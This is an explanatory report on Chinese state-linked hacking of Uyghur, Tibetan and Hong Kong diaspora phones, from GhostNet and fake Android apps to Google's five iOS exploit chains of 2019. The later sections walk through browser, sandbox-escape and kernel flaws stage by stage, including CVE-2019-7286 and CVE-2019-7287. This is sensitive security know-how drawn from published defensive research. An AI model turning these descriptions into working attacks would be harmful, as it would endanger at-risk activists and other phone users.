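# Chinese mobile exploit chains and watering holes against Uyghur, Tibetan and Hong Kong communities

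## Who is targeted and how a web page can infect a phone

Since at least 2016, hackers working in the interest of the Chinese state have used infected websites, tailored links and fake apps to break into the phones of Uyghurs, Tibetans and Hong Kong activists. Security researchers have caught enough of these campaigns to describe in detail how they work. Their findings also raise the question of whether these communities serve as a proving ground, where the hackers develop tools or skills that they later use on other targets. The other targets considered here are employees of technology companies, including AI laboratories.

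### The three diasporas

The Uyghurs are a Turkic, mostly Muslim people whose homeland is Xinjiang, in northwestern China. Many of them prefer to call it East Turkistan. About 12 million live there. *Mapping the Uyghur Diaspora* (Irwin, 2023) estimates that a little over half a million live in 38 other countries and territories. Nearly four in five of them are in Central Asia, including 297,000 in Kazakhstan. Turkey has about 50,000 and the United States about 10,000. The Central Asian numbers are probably too low, since some Uyghurs there register as members of the majority ethnic group. A community's size is a poor guide to its political importance. The World Uyghur Congress, the largest umbrella organisation, is based in Munich, although Germany has at most 1,500 Uyghurs.

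The Tibetan exile community is smaller. The Migration Policy Institute, using figures from the Central Tibetan Administration, the government-in-exile in Dharamsala, India, put it at about 102,000 people across India, Nepal and Bhutan in 2022, down from about 123,000 in 2007. It is also unusually organised, with 91,000 voters registered for the exile election of April 2026, according to Arab News' *Exiled Tibetans to elect government in vote condemned by China*. Few people now arrive from Tibet. Sehgal (2026), in *Numbers of Tibetan exiles plummet as China tightens grip*, reported 81 arrivals in the past five years, against more than 12,000 between 1995 and 1999. With so few people leaving, calls and messages matter more for getting news out.

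Of the three communities, the Hong Kong diaspora became a political target most recently. More than 200,000 people have left the city since Beijing imposed the National Security Law in 2020, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Some remain politically active abroad, and Hong Kong police have issued arrest warrants and bounties for 19 activists.

### Why Beijing watches them

Radio Free Asia's *China's TNR* (2026), an account of a meeting with congressional staff in Washington, describes Uyghur, Tibetan and Hong Kong communities as targets of "one evolving system". TNR stands for transnational repression, which Dirks, Aljizawi and colleagues (2026), in *Response to request for information from the Research Directorate*, define as what states or their proxies do to silence, deter or punish dissent outside the state's borders.

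In leaked documents on Xinjiang, Chinese security planners made it a priority to monitor the "movements, thoughts, daily activities, and associations" of Uyghurs who travel abroad, and of their families. *Weaponized Words* (2025), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, quotes the passage. Citizen Lab thinks the aim is to control the diaspora's ties to the homeland, the flow of information about conditions there, and the diaspora's influence on world opinion.

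Much of the pressure on Uyghurs abroad comes through their families. Police in Xinjiang have families call their relatives abroad and urge them to keep quiet, often with an officer on the call. In *Fading Ties*, Szadziewski (2026) interviewed a man whose father and brother had to pass on a script from the local police in 2020. Another interviewee, Enver, said Chinese security agents approached him abroad in 2017 and offered to arrange a family reunion in a third country if he informed on other Uyghurs. He refused, and lost contact with his mother and brothers.

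An exile's phone therefore also holds information about people who never left. The contact list and call history show which household in Kashgar still talks to someone in Munich, and that can be enough to get the household into trouble. Szadziewski notes that a leaked government database gave "overseas communications" as a cause for internment. An independent register of detained people has 304 cases in which the recorded reason is "having relatives abroad". Chinese officials say that the law protects Uyghurs' freedom of communication. Human Rights Watch (2025) found that contacting loved ones abroad can also lead to arrest in Tibetan areas.

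In Hong Kong, exiles' relatives can also face prosecution. In February 2026 a court convicted the father of Anna Kwok, an activist exiled in the United States, of handling an absconder's money because of an insurance policy he had opened for her when she was two. It was the first time Hong Kong had convicted a relative over an exile's peaceful activism. The case did not depend on a hacked phone, but prosecutors could use a family's messages about money as evidence in a similar case.

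Companies sell tools for sorting such material. The Chinese hacking contractor I-Soon used stolen Tibetan email to demonstrate a platform that maps a person's "interpersonal network", according to the American broadcaster VOA (2024).

### One visit, stage by stage

In a hypothetical attack, a Uyghur woman in Istanbul whose brother still lives in Kashgar opens a Uyghur-language news site on her phone, as she does most days. Some weeks earlier, hackers broke into the site's server and added a line of code to its pages. The site is now a watering hole, a site that attackers infect because their targets are likely to visit it.

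The page looks normal, but a line the attackers added makes the visitor's browser fetch a script from a second server, which they control. Like ordinary web traffic, the request includes her browser and operating system. The script can collect more, such as her language and time zone. Collecting these details is called device profiling. BlackBerry (2019), apparently quoting the security firm Volexity, described one group that deployed a profiling tool called Scanbox and another that served attack code to Android phones.

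An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to make a device do something its owner did not allow. Attackers profile visitors' devices because an exploit tends to work only on particular software versions. One that hackers sent to Tibetans worked on iPhones running iOS 11.0 through 11.4, according to TibCERT, a Tibetan computer-security group. Attackers with several exploits can combine them in an exploit kit, which automatically sends each visiting device the one that fits. They can also use the profile to avoid infecting visitors who don't interest them, though not all do.

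Her phone is a match, so the server sends a browser exploit. Most web pages contain small programs written by strangers, and a browser has to run them while keeping track of what each part of its memory holds. In one common type of flaw, the browser keeps using a piece of memory after releasing it for other purposes. A hostile page can fill that memory with data the attackers chose. The browser then uses this data as if it were its own, which gives the attackers a way to work towards running their code inside the browser.

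At this point they still can't read her messages, because phones confine each app and web page to a sandbox, a restricted area from which code cannot reach the files of other apps. So they next need a sandbox escape, an exploit that breaks out, typically through a mistake in a system service that the browser still has permission to use.

The attackers next target the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls what every other program can access. A kernel exploit corrupts the data that the kernel uses to enforce those limits. The attackers can then give their own program the highest privileges and make the phone accept software that Apple or Google never approved. Some attacks don't need a separate sandbox escape because the browser can already reach the kernel flaw. The whole sequence, from web page to full control, is called an exploit chain, and it fails if a software update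 has fixed any of the flaws it relies on.

Once the exploits succeed, they install an implant, which is the spyware itself. Beer (2019), a researcher at Google's Project Zero, ran the implant from the iPhone chains that Google discovered in 2019 on a phone of his own. The implant gave no visible sign that it was running. It requested new commands from its server every 60 seconds and could send the phone's location up to once a minute, enough to plot a trip to Amsterdam as a trail of pins on a map.

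The implant starts uploading data as soon as it runs. In Beer's test, it uploaded contacts, call history, photos, notes, voice memos and email, along with the stored data of a fixed list of apps, including WhatsApp, Telegram and the Chinese messenger WeChat. End-to-end encryption did not prevent this, because it protects messages only while they travel between phones, and the implant copied the readable messages stored on the phone. It then sent everything to the server unencrypted, so anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network could also have read it.

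Restarting the phone removed this implant until the next visit to an infected page. But by then the implant had copied the keychain, the phone's store of passwords and login tokens. Beer could use a stolen token to open a Gmail account from another computer, so an attacker could still read a victim's mail after the restart.

### Links, clicks and days

Attackers can also send a tailored link instead of waiting for a target to visit a website. They write the message for one person, using a false identity and giving a plausible reason to open the link. Citizen Lab's *Missing Link* (2019) documents the first known case of such links being used to deliver phone exploits to Tibetan groups. One sender used the invented identity "Jason Wu".

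A tailored link is a one-click attack because the target has to open it. A zero-click attack requires no action from the target. For example, a malformed attachment can exploit a flaw in the software that processes it when the message arrives. Watering holes fall between the two. The target has to visit a website, but it is one she would have visited anyway. Advice not to click on unknown links doesn't protect her, because she receives no strange message that might make her suspicious.

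The other distinction is between zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before the maker has released a fix, and n-days, which they exploit after the fix exists, on devices whose owners haven't updated. N-days take much less work to exploit, because a skilled reader can locate the flaw by studying the fix. The line between the two can blur. The code of WebKit, the engine inside Apple's browser, is public, so attackers can often study a fix before it reaches users, as Samuel Groß of Project Zero pointed out in Help Net Security's *Google discovers websites exploiting iPhones, pushing spying implants en masse*. Updating protects a device against n-days. The Tibetans known to have opened the 2019 links had installed the relevant patches and were not harmed, Malay Mail (2019) reported.

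### What a watering hole costs

Once attackers have a working exploit chain and an infected site, infecting one more visitor takes almost no extra effort. But every visit risks exposing the chain, because somebody could notice odd traffic and report it to a researcher. Once the software maker fixes the flaws, the exploits work only on phones that haven't been updated.

If each exposure independently has a probability *p* of revealing the attack, the probability that the attack is still secret after *n* exposures is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in 10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, an attack sent through twenty tailored links has a 99.8 percent chance of staying secret. A watering hole that attacks 5,000 visits a week has about an 86 percent chance of being discovered within four weeks.

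This is why the 2019 discovery surprised people. Beer (2019), the post that announced it, described a campaign that had run for at least two years, using hacked sites with thousands of visitors a week and "no target discrimination". Axios' *A new window onto China's Uighur spying* argued that because phone exploits are scarce and states are reluctant to waste them, spreading them so widely makes sense only for a rich government that wants to watch a whole population. Beer similarly argued that people should consider the price of watching one more possible dissident, rather than focus on the "million dollar dissident", whose phone alone justifies the price of an exploit chain.

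The value of *p* also depends on who the visitors are. Unlike a large technology company, a small Uyghur news site usually has no one to look for strange traffic, and few outsiders read it. Attackers can expect a watering hole there to last longer and to reach mostly the people they want. They may also not mind much if it is found. Patrick Wardle, a security researcher, guessed in Ars Technica that a state with plenty of money had bought the iPhone chains, and that the operators were either inexperienced or "didn’t really care if they got caught".

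All of this makes the diasporas attractive targets for mass surveillance. It is less clear whether they are also attractive for practising attacks meant for others. A hacker with a new zero-day who wanted to break into the phone of one engineer at an AI laboratory would do better to use it on the engineer first, because using it on thousands of other visitors would risk exposing it. But a trial among people with few defenders might stay hidden for years, and even if it were exposed and the exploit stopped working, the hackers could still use the implant, the server software and their experience.

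### Four claims and a rival

"Proving ground" bundles together four claims, each of which could be true without the others.

1. Order: exploits appear against these communities before they appear against other targets. Dated samples can test this, but only for attacks that somebody caught and published. A company that finds spyware on an employee's phone may never say so, and then the diaspora case looks like the earlier one.
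2. Hands: the same developers or operators serve both missions. Shared code or servers would point this way. Contracts, leaked staff records and indictments would be better, because hackers also buy, copy and steal one another's tools.
3. Transfer: a tool first used here later reaches the phones of technology employees. The proof would be the same exploit or implant on such a phone at a later date. An attack on an employee's laptop by the same group would not be enough.
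4. Intent: the attackers choose these communities for practice. This needs evidence of what they or their customers were thinking, such as internal plans. Behaviour could also help. People who only wanted to test a chain would have little use for a victim's photos and voice memos.

The rival explanation is that surveillance of these groups is an end in itself. Considerable evidence supports it, because Chinese authorities also seek the same information by methods that teach nobody how to hack a phone. They have ordered Tibetans with relatives in exile to install a monitoring app, according to Tibet Watch's *Families of exiled Tibetans ordered to install cell phone spyware*. The NZ Herald reported that police in Xinjiang confiscated Uyghurs' phones and sometimes returned them months later with spyware on them. Chinese authorities also recruit informants abroad. Safeguard Defenders, a human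 rights group, studied Uyghurs in Turkey whom Chinese police pressed to spy on their neighbours, and found threats against family at home in every case. Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2026) describes similar demands on Uyghur Australians who visit Xinjiang.

The rival account directly contradicts only the claim that the diasporas were chosen for practice. A government could want the Uyghurs' messages for their own sake, hire contractors to get them, and later send those contractors, now experienced, after other people. The diasporas might then still have been targeted first, by the same people who went on to attack others using what they had learned. A technology employee would face the same danger either way.

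## 2009 to 2018: from infected email attachments to the first phone spyware

### GhostNet

Hackers attacked exiles' office computers, mostly by email, before they attacked exiles' phones. Tibetan groups reported such emails as early as 2002. In 2008 the Dalai Lama's representative in Geneva asked a researcher to check the computers at the Dalai Lama's private office in Dharamsala. The researcher belonged to the Information Warfare Monitor, a joint project of Citizen Lab and the SecDev Group, a Canadian think tank. *Tracking GhostNet*, the project's 2009 report, describes what the team found there and at other Tibetan offices.

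The researchers found that one of the private office's 23 computers was infected with two families of malware, both in contact with servers in China. The computer uploaded several documents while they recorded its traffic. One contained thousands of email addresses, and another discussed the negotiating position of the Dalai Lama's envoy in talks with Beijing.

The team could not prove how the malware got in, but an email attachment was a likely route. In July 2008 somebody posing as the Free Tibet campaign emailed a Tibet support network a Word document about identity books for exiles. The document exploited a flaw in Word to install malware from one of the two families. Only 11 of 34 antivirus programs recognised it.

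The researchers then traced this malware to its control servers, guessed the addresses of the web pages from which the operators ran it, and found that anyone could open them. The pages listed 1,295 infected computers in 103 countries. Close to 30 percent belonged to high-value targets such as foreign ministries, embassies and news organisations. The operators could order any of these computers to download gh0st RAT, a free remote-control program that can switch on a microphone or webcam. The team named this network GhostNet. The other malware family, which had its own servers, had sent out the documents from the Dalai Lama's office, so it is not known what GhostNet's operators took.

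GhostNet's logs provide an early test of whether new attacks reach these communities first, and the Tibetans seem to have been one target among many. The oldest infection dates from May 2007. In December 2007 the operators infected several computers at the Tibetan government-in-exile and 113 in Taiwan, most of them at a trade-promotion council. They infected the computer in the Dalai Lama's office in August 2008, in a wave that also hit the New York office of the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche.

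The operators of gh0st RAT connected from Hainan, a Chinese island with a military signals-intelligence base. The team thought the Chinese state was the most obvious explanation but did not rule out others, including criminals who sold what they stole. The Chinese government denied any involvement, according to the Berkman Klein Center at Harvard.

The team reported the case of a young woman who had worked for Drewla, a Tibetan group that chatted online with people in China. When she went home to Tibet, Chinese officers detained her for two months and showed her transcripts of her chats going back years. The team also found malware on a Drewla computer, but the transcripts could also have come from monitoring of the chat service.

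### Google and the activists' email

In January 2010 Google disclosed that an attack from China, later known as Operation Aurora, had penetrated its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. It is the earliest reported operation to reach both a technology company and activists' email accounts.

Google's *A new approach to China* (2010) reported evidence that a primary goal of the hackers was to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. They appear to have reached only two accounts, where they saw subject lines and account details such as the date of creation, but no messages. They also targeted at least twenty other large companies, in fields from finance to chemicals.

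Google's investigation of the Aurora attack also found that outsiders had been routinely reading the Gmail of dozens of people in the United States, China and Europe who campaigned for human rights in China. Google described this as "independent of the attack on Google". The outsiders had most likely used phishing (fake messages that trick people into giving up their passwords) or put malware on the campaigners' own computers.

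We can learn little about phones from this. Google's statement does not mention them, and the hackers' known way in was a zero-day in Internet Explorer, according to a report circulated by Information Security News, a mailing list. Aurora also fits poorly with the idea that activists serve as a proving ground. If Google was right about the goal, the hackers attacked a technology company partly to read activists' email, rather than practising on activists first. Aurora is better evidence that the same operators may want to target both activists and technology companies.

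### Spyware the victim had to install

In the first known phone attacks on Tibetans and Uyghurs, the hackers sent an app and relied on the victim to install it, without using any exploits.

In December 2012 a security expert in the Tibetan community emailed a member of the exile parliament two genuine Android apps, the Korean messenger KakaoTalk and the radio player TuneIn. Tibetans were looking for alternatives to WeChat because they worried that its owner, Tencent, might monitor them for the Chinese government. Six weeks later, a prominent Tibetan political figure received what looked like the same email from the same expert, with identical text, but both apps now contained spyware. The hackers had probably taken the original from the parliamentarian's compromised email account, according to Citizen Lab's *Permission to Spy* (2013).

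To install the apps, the recipient had to allow software from outside Google's store and then approve a long list of permissions. These steps were less of an obstacle for the many Tibetans, particularly inside Tibet, who had limited access to the store and were used to passing apps around as files. The altered KakaoTalk still worked as a messenger while collecting contacts, call history and text messages in the background. None of the three phone antivirus apps that Citizen Lab tried detected it.

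The spyware also checked incoming text messages for a secret code. If a message contained the code, the spyware hid it from the user and replied with the identifiers of the cell tower the phone was using. Most criminals could do little with this information, but somebody with access to a phone company's systems could use it to locate the phone or start a wiretap. Citizen Lab acknowledged that the hackers may simply have collected whatever they could.

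In a second case, in March 2013, hackers took over the email account of a well-known Tibetan activist and sent the activist's contacts an Android app about a human rights conference in Geneva, supposedly from the World Uyghur Congress. According to Kaspersky's *Android Trojan Found in Targeted Attack* (2013), the app displayed a letter from the organisers while it gathered contacts, call logs, text messages and the phone's location, which it uploaded when the hackers sent it a command by text message.

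In its press release, the Russian security firm Kaspersky (2013) called this the first targeted attack of its kind to use fully functional Android malware. The KakaoTalk email was nearly ten weeks older, but Citizen Lab had not yet published it. Companies such as FinFisher were also already selling phone spyware to governments, so the first published attack may not have been the first. Citizen Lab found no technical connection between the two attacks on activists.

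Both programs were apparently unfinished. The altered KakaoTalk misspelled "android" in two of its permission requests, so those requests had no effect. The conference app was full of debugging messages in Chinese. In a loose sense the attackers were testing on live targets, but the KakaoTalk attack came within weeks of a specific change in what Tibetans were using, which looks more like the work of a team hurrying to keep up with the people it was watching. The server behind the conference app also offered a version about the islands that China and Japan dispute, so its operators probably had other targets from the start.

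In September 2014, during the Occupy Central protests for free elections in Hong Kong, activists received WhatsApp messages from an unknown number recommending an Android app for coordinating the protests. The app, supposedly made by a local group of activist programmers, was spyware. On the server that controlled it, researchers at the security firm Lacoon found a second program, written for iPhones, which they called Xsser. According to *Lacoon Discovers Xsser mRAT, the First Advanced Chinese iOS Trojan* (Bublil, Brodie and Bashan, 2014), Xsser could collect the phone's address book, text messages, call logs, photos, an archive of Tencent chats, its approximate location and the passwords in its keychain.

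The iPhone implant discovered in 2019 collected much of the same data. Xsser, however, had no means of breaking into a phone. It ran only on a jailbroken iPhone, one whose owner has removed Apple's restrictions on what software it accepts. The owner, or someone else holding the phone, would then have had to add the hackers' server to an unofficial app store and install Xsser from there.

Lacoon suspected a state because attacks covering both iPhones and Android phones were rare, and because Chinese-speaking hackers were using this one against protesters. In *Just the Facts* (2014), the rival firm Lookout considered talk of Chinese state sponsorship speculative. Lookout had seen no evidence that anyone ever distributed Xsser, and only the shared server tied the spyware to the protesters. Lookout's reading seems safer because, although hackers certainly sent Hong Kong activists Android spyware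 in 2014, there is no known iPhone victim.

### Seven years of the same app

In January 2016, the American security firm Palo Alto Networks exposed Scarlet Mimic, a group that spies on Uyghur and Tibetan activists. The firm's report cited Citizen Lab's earlier work, as Citizen Lab (2016) noted. The group started with Windows and Mac malware and added an Android program, MobileOrder, in 2015.

Check Point Research's *7 Years of Scarlet Mimic's Mobile Surveillance Campaign Targeting Uyghurs* (2022) counted more than 20 variants of the MobileOrder malware between 2015 and August 2022. The Israeli firm judged it "relatively unsophisticated". The malware's developers hadn't adapted it to how newer versions of Android handle permissions. As with the apps of 2013, the victim had to open it, thinking it was a document, photo or recording. The disguises included a book by Dolkun Isa, then president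 of the World Uyghur Congress, and an audio file labelled as the Quran.

This crude program recorded phone calls and could switch on the microphone at a set time. Later versions tracked the phone's location continuously. The operators could also send texts or place calls from the victim's phone and then delete the record, which let them contact the victim's friends while posing as the victim. Check Point Research could not identify any successful infection, but reasoned that the group was unlikely to have continued for seven years without some success.

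MobileOrder hardly turned up outside the Uyghur community, which suggests that Uyghurs were not test subjects for a program meant for wider use. Most of the apps had Uyghur names and content about Xinjiang or Islam. The one clear exception was an Arabic file showing people wanted by a Yemeni province. Scarlet Mimic seems to have had a standing assignment to watch Uyghurs, and other groups were still sending them fake apps in the 2020s.

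### Who else the same hackers attacked

Citizen Lab's *Communities @ Risk*, published in November 2014, is the best evidence from this period on whether the same hackers also targeted companies. Ten civil society groups took part over four years. Five were Tibetan and three worked on human rights in China, according to an account published by TAHR, a Taiwanese human rights association. The groups shared suspicious emails, attachments and network traffic, and the researchers visited their offices and interviewed staff.

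To decide which attacks belonged together, Citizen Lab compared the senders' addresses, the control servers, the malware's code and the stories the emails told. This produced ten campaigns. The researchers also gave each attack a score, which they called the Targeted Threat Index:

threat index = social engineering score × technical score

The social engineering score measures the effort that went into fooling the recipient. The KakaoTalk email, built on a stolen private message, scored 5 for social engineering and 1.25 for its malware, for an overall score of 5 × 1.25 = 6.25. A generic email with malware of the same quality might score 2 × 1.25 = 2.5. The attackers mostly put their effort into social engineering. Citizen Lab's press release, *Civil Society Organizations Face Onslaught of Persistent Computer Espionage Attacks* (2014), described the technical sophistication of even the most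 successful attacks as generally low.

The attackers were also persistent. In February 2012 the director of one Tibetan group received a spreadsheet from someone posing as Cheng Li, a China scholar at the Brookings Institution. The director and the researchers replied that the file wouldn't open on a Mac. Four days later the impostor sent a link to a page with malware for both Windows and Mac.

Five of the ten campaigns were connected to hackers known for attacking governments and industry, according to the study's summary as reposted by MPICT (2014), a technology-education centre. The best known was APT1, a group that had broken into 141 organisations in 20 industries and that the security firm Mandiant linked to a unit of the Chinese military. Citizen Lab's *APT1’s GLASSES* (2013) traced an email sent to the head of a Tibetan rights organisation in 2010 to the same group. Another operation,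 NetTraveler, which also targeted energy companies and military contractors, sent many of its emails to Tibetans from a server that Kaspersky had identified as its hub.

The APT1 case comes closest to the proving-ground pattern. The program sent to the Tibetan organisation was very likely an earlier, simpler version of one Mandiant later described in its report on industrial espionage. But APT1 had been active since at least 2006, and nobody has shown that the early version was used against Tibetans before companies. The study does support the conclusion that the same hackers, or at least people sharing their servers and tools, attacked both kinds of target. These attacks were all on computers. Citizen Lab still considered phone malware "relatively rare" in espionage, and its study had found only the KakaoTalk and TuneIn apps.

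### Cheap tools for poor targets

Citizen Lab's *Familiar Feeling* (2018) observed that attacks on Tibetans had relied heavily on attachments with known exploits and basic remote-control programs, and suggested that this might reflect a "basic risk-reward calculation". An old exploit works against a small organisation that doesn't update its computers, and attackers who use a better one risk exposing that exploit for no gain. Citizen Lab also estimated that the infrastructure for one extensive phishing operation against Tibetans had cost slightly over $1,000.

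iPhone exploits seemed too valuable to use on more than a few targets. Researchers had yet to discover the exploit links that Tibetans received in 2018 and 2019.

There had been exceptions on computers. In the summer of 2012, hackers used a zero-day in Flash against one of the China-focused groups in Citizen Lab's study. Citizen Lab thought it notable that they would risk one on such a target. That December, the Finnish firm F-Secure reported a watering hole on a website connected to the Dalai Lama. It infected Macs through a flaw in Java and used the same infrastructure as NetTraveler. Kaspersky documented similar attacks through Uyghur websites.

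The belief that attackers relied on cheap tools also depended on which attacks people could see. Participants in *Communities @ Risk* mainly forwarded suspicious-looking emails, but a watering hole infects people through a website they visit, so there was no email to forward. Citizen Lab could detect some infected pages by monitoring an office network, but not when someone visited them on a phone at home. When *Familiar Feeling* appeared in August 2018, hacked websites were already infecting iPhones, but no researcher had yet reported it.

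## 2016 to 2019: the five iPhone exploit chains

Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tracks government-backed hackers, found the hacked websites early in 2019. Azad (2020) credits Clément Lecigne, a member of the group, with discovering the exploits. The group collected five complete exploit chains. Project Zero, the Google team that looks for zero-days so that software makers can fix them, then spent months analyzing the code.

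Beer and Samuel Groß published their analysis on 29 August 2019. The chains used fourteen flaws: seven in the browser, five in the kernel and two that allowed a sandbox escape. Together they worked on almost every version from iOS 10, released in September 2016, to iOS 12. Beer wrote only that the hackers were targeting iPhone users "in certain communities". Others reported that the sites were Uyghur.

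### Which iPhones the chains could attack

A kernel exploit relies on memory locations that vary with the phone model and iOS version, so each chain carries a list of the combinations it supports. These lists are the best guide to when the hackers used each chain. The dates in the table show when the supported iOS versions were the newest.

| Chain | iOS versions | When they were newest | Flaws used after the browser | Zero-day or already patched |
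|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0.1 to 10.1.1 | September to December 2016 | Kernel: a graphics driver writes past the end of its memory | Probably a zero-day |
| 2 | 10.3 to 10.3.3 | March to September 2017 | Kernel: a driver for graphics buffers miscounts the users of an object | Zero-day throughout; Apple fixed it in December 2017 |
| 3 | 11.0 to 11.4 | September 2017 to July 2018 | Sandbox escape: a missing check on messages between programs. Kernel: a video driver frees the same memory repeatedly | Probably zero-days |
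| 4 | 12.0 to 12.1 | September to December 2018 | Sandbox escape: a settings service releases an object it doesn't own. Kernel: a driver copies data without checking the length | Zero-days; Apple fixed both on 7 February 2019 |
| 5 | 11.4.1 to 12.1.2 | July 2018 to January 2019 | Kernel: an unfinished feature miscounts the users of an object | Zero-day until Apple fixed it on 22 January 2019 |

"Probably" in the last column means that the hackers had zero-days if they used the chain while the iOS versions it targeted were current. They could also have written the chain later, for people who hadn't updated.

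The table leaves out the seven browser flaws because the hackers used them more or less interchangeably to reach whichever kernel exploit fitted the phone. Groß (2019), in *JSC Exploits*, could not tell for many of the flaws whether the hackers had exploited them before or after Apple's fix. Four of the seven involve the browser's compiler, which turns a web page's program into fast machine code. To save time, the compiler makes assumptions about what each step of the program can change. If one is wrong, the browser can treat a number that the page supplied as the address of an object in memory.

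None of the chains worked on the iPhone XS or XR, whose A12 chip lets the phone check a cryptographic signature on the code the browser generates. The exploits stopped if they detected one of these phones. The hackers attacked only Safari, although Groß noted that Chrome on the iPhone had the same flaws.

### The mistakes in Apple's code

Several of the flaws are counting errors. iOS counts how many parts of the system are using an object in memory and frees the memory when the count reaches zero. If a programming mistake lowers the count once too often, the system frees memory that is still in use, and an attacker can put a fake object there.

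Beer's *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 2* (2019) describes a simple reference-counting bug. A program could ask the graphics buffer driver to notify it when some work was finished. If the program made the same request twice, the driver released a reference to the object involved and returned an error. The error caused the surrounding code to release the reference again, so the count fell by two instead of one.

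Chain 5 used a counting error in a feature called vouchers, which Apple added to the kernel in 2014 and apparently never finished. According to Beer's *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 5* (2019), calling the faulty function in the intended way would have crashed the phone at once. Beer concluded that in four years, probably nobody at Apple had ever called it. The function was still on every iPhone, and code in any sandbox could reach it.

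Chain 1 exploited a mistake in how the graphics driver handled groups of entries sent by programs. Apple's programmers had reserved memory for six entries per group, but the format allowed seven. A program that sent seven could make the kernel write beyond the reserved memory (Beer, *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 1*, 2019).

The sandbox escape in chain 3 used a bug that Apple introduced in iOS 11 when it rewrote code that handles messages between programs. Each item in a message has a number that identifies its type. The old code checked that this number was within the permitted range, but the new code checked only that it was not one particular value, so nearly every invalid number got through. Project Zero's *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 3* (2019) argues that code review, a basic test or fuzzing (feeding a program random input to see whether it breaks) should have caught the bug quickly.

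Beer concluded from these cases that some of Apple's code had never worked and that some had probably reached customers with little testing or review. The criticism is fair for the voucher feature and the chain 3 rewrite, but less convincing as an account of all five chains, because some of the flaws were hard to find even for a specialist who knew what to look for. Beer had been searching for the kind of mistake behind chain 2 since late 2016, but found this instance only in October 2017, after the hackers had apparently stopped using it.

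Apple had also allowed Safari's web page process to access graphics drivers directly, so chains 1 and 2 needed no sandbox escape. Chain 5 didn't need one either, because its flaw was in the kernel. Apple has since moved graphics hardware access into a separate, sandboxed process. Beer (2023) examined a later chain in which the attackers needed an additional exploit to get from the web page into that process.

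### Chain 4, stage by stage

Chain 4 needed an exploit for every stage, and the two flaws it used after compromising the browser were still unpatched when Google found the chain. Suppose someone with an iPhone 8 running iOS 12.0.1 opens one of the infected sites in October 2018.

The browser exploit for this version makes Safari free the memory holding an object's properties while the web page can still access that memory. Safari then reuses the memory for an internal list that no web page should be able to touch. The hackers tamper with the list so that they can read and change the browser's memory. They then overwrite some of the machine code the browser has prepared for the page, and the browser runs their program instead.

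While still inside the sandbox, the program halts everything else in its browser process and checks a system setting that the exploit sets to an unusual value on every phone it infects. If the setting already has that value, the implant is running, so the program goes to sleep.

The chain next escapes the sandbox through CVE-2019-7286, a flaw in the background service that stores apps' preferences. (CVE numbers are the standard labels for publicly known flaws.) This service runs outside any sandbox with the highest user privileges, but web pages' processes are allowed to send it messages. Beer's *In-the-wild iOS Exploit Chain 4* traces the flaw to a feature for sending several requests in one bundle. The service lists the requests, replaces each one with its reply, and then releases everything on the list.

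Some requests, however, don't produce a reply. The original request then stays on the list, and the service releases it as if it were a reply, even though it still belongs to the bundle. Moments later the service releases the bundle, which releases the same request again. The hackers try to get their own data into the freed memory between the two releases by sending large amounts of it from three parallel threads while a fourth sends the faulty bundle. Project Zero's *CVE-2019-7286* classifies the flaw as a use-after-free and describes managing the lifetime of such objects by hand as "tricky".

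If the timing works, the hackers gain control of the service. iOS runs only approved code, so they can't give the service a new program and instead string together fragments of Apple's code that are already in memory. They use the service only to open a connection to a particular device driver and pass that connection back to the browser process, which could not have opened it itself.

That driver contains the kernel flaw, CVE-2019-7287. One of its functions begins by copying part of a block of data supplied by the caller. The block includes the number of bytes to copy, and the function never checks that number. Beer described the flaw as easy to find and exploit. According to Beer's *CVE-2019-7287* (2020), it affected every version from iOS 10 to iOS 12.1.3.

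The hackers use this flaw twice. First, they request too many bytes, so the kernel also copies neighbouring memory, including the address of one of its own objects, to a place where they can read it. They then use a second oversized copy to add an extra reference to that object to the kernel's records. Because the kernel never counted this reference, they can make the kernel free the object while keeping access to it. They replace it with a fake object that lets them read and change the kernel's memory.

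The hackers then remove the remaining restrictions by lifting the sandbox from their program, changing the rule about where programs may run from, and adding the implant's fingerprint to the kernel's list of trusted software. Finally, they save the implant in a folder for temporary files and start it, without the user doing anything except opening a web page.

### Seven days in February 2019

Google reported the two flaws to Apple on 1 February 2019 with a seven-day deadline. Apple released iOS 12.1.4, an unscheduled update, on 7 February.

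Apple's *About the security content of iOS 12.1.4* (2019) gave little indication of how serious the two flaws were. It described each as a memory corruption issue that could give an app extra privileges, and did not mention that anyone had exploited them. The first item listed was a fault in Group FaceTime that let a caller make another person's phone answer. Apple credited the two memory corruption flaws to Lecigne, Beer, Groß and an anonymous researcher, so someone outside Google may also have found them.

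The same day, Ben Hawkes, who led Project Zero, wrote on Twitter that hackers had exploited both flaws as zero-days, as reported in 9to5Mac's *Google researcher says iOS 12.1.4 fixes two zero-day vulnerabilities*. His post was the first public sign of the campaign. By 12 March, outside researchers had reproduced the flaw in the preferences service, and Jamf Threat Labs' *Analysis and Reproduction of iOS/OSX Vulnerability* (2019) explained it in detail. The public did not learn of the victims or the websites until the end of August.

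By the time Google reported the flaws, an up-to-date iPhone was probably already safe from the chains as Google found them. Apple had fixed the kernel flaw behind chain 5 in iOS 12.1.3 on 22 January. Apple (2019) credited the discovery to Brandon Azad of Project Zero and to Qixun Zhao, who had used the flaw to win a hacking contest the previous November. Chain 4 only supported versions up to 12.1. But its two flaws were still unpatched in 12.1.3, and the hackers had already adapted old exploits to new versions several times.

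The attackers had dropped chain 4 by choice. Beer says they did so because chain 5 was far more reliable, as it relied on a single flaw after the browser exploit and didn't involve a race against the preferences service.

### When the hackers wrote the chains

Google collected the chains in 2019, so the claim that the campaign had run for at least two years depends on estimating the code's age. Beer's main evidence is how chain 1 takes control of the kernel. It uses the real kernel task port, an iOS object that lets whoever holds it read and write all of the kernel's memory. In March 2017, with iOS 10.3, Apple blocked ordinary programs from using that port, and developers of later exploits had to build a fake one instead. Beer therefore thought that the hackers had written chain 1 around the time of iOS 10 and had been able to break into a fully updated iPhone for at least two years.

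The later chains fit this pattern and look like the work of people who were responding to each iOS release as it came out. Chain 2, which starts with iOS 10.3, uses a copy of the protected object to get around Apple's new block. iOS 11 removed a function that exploit developers had used to make the kernel recycle freed memory, so chain 3 instead uses up so much memory that the kernel has to start recycling. Azad counted at least three independent solutions to that problem, including this one. Chain 3 also supports the iPhone 8 and iPhone X from the iOS versions they launched with.

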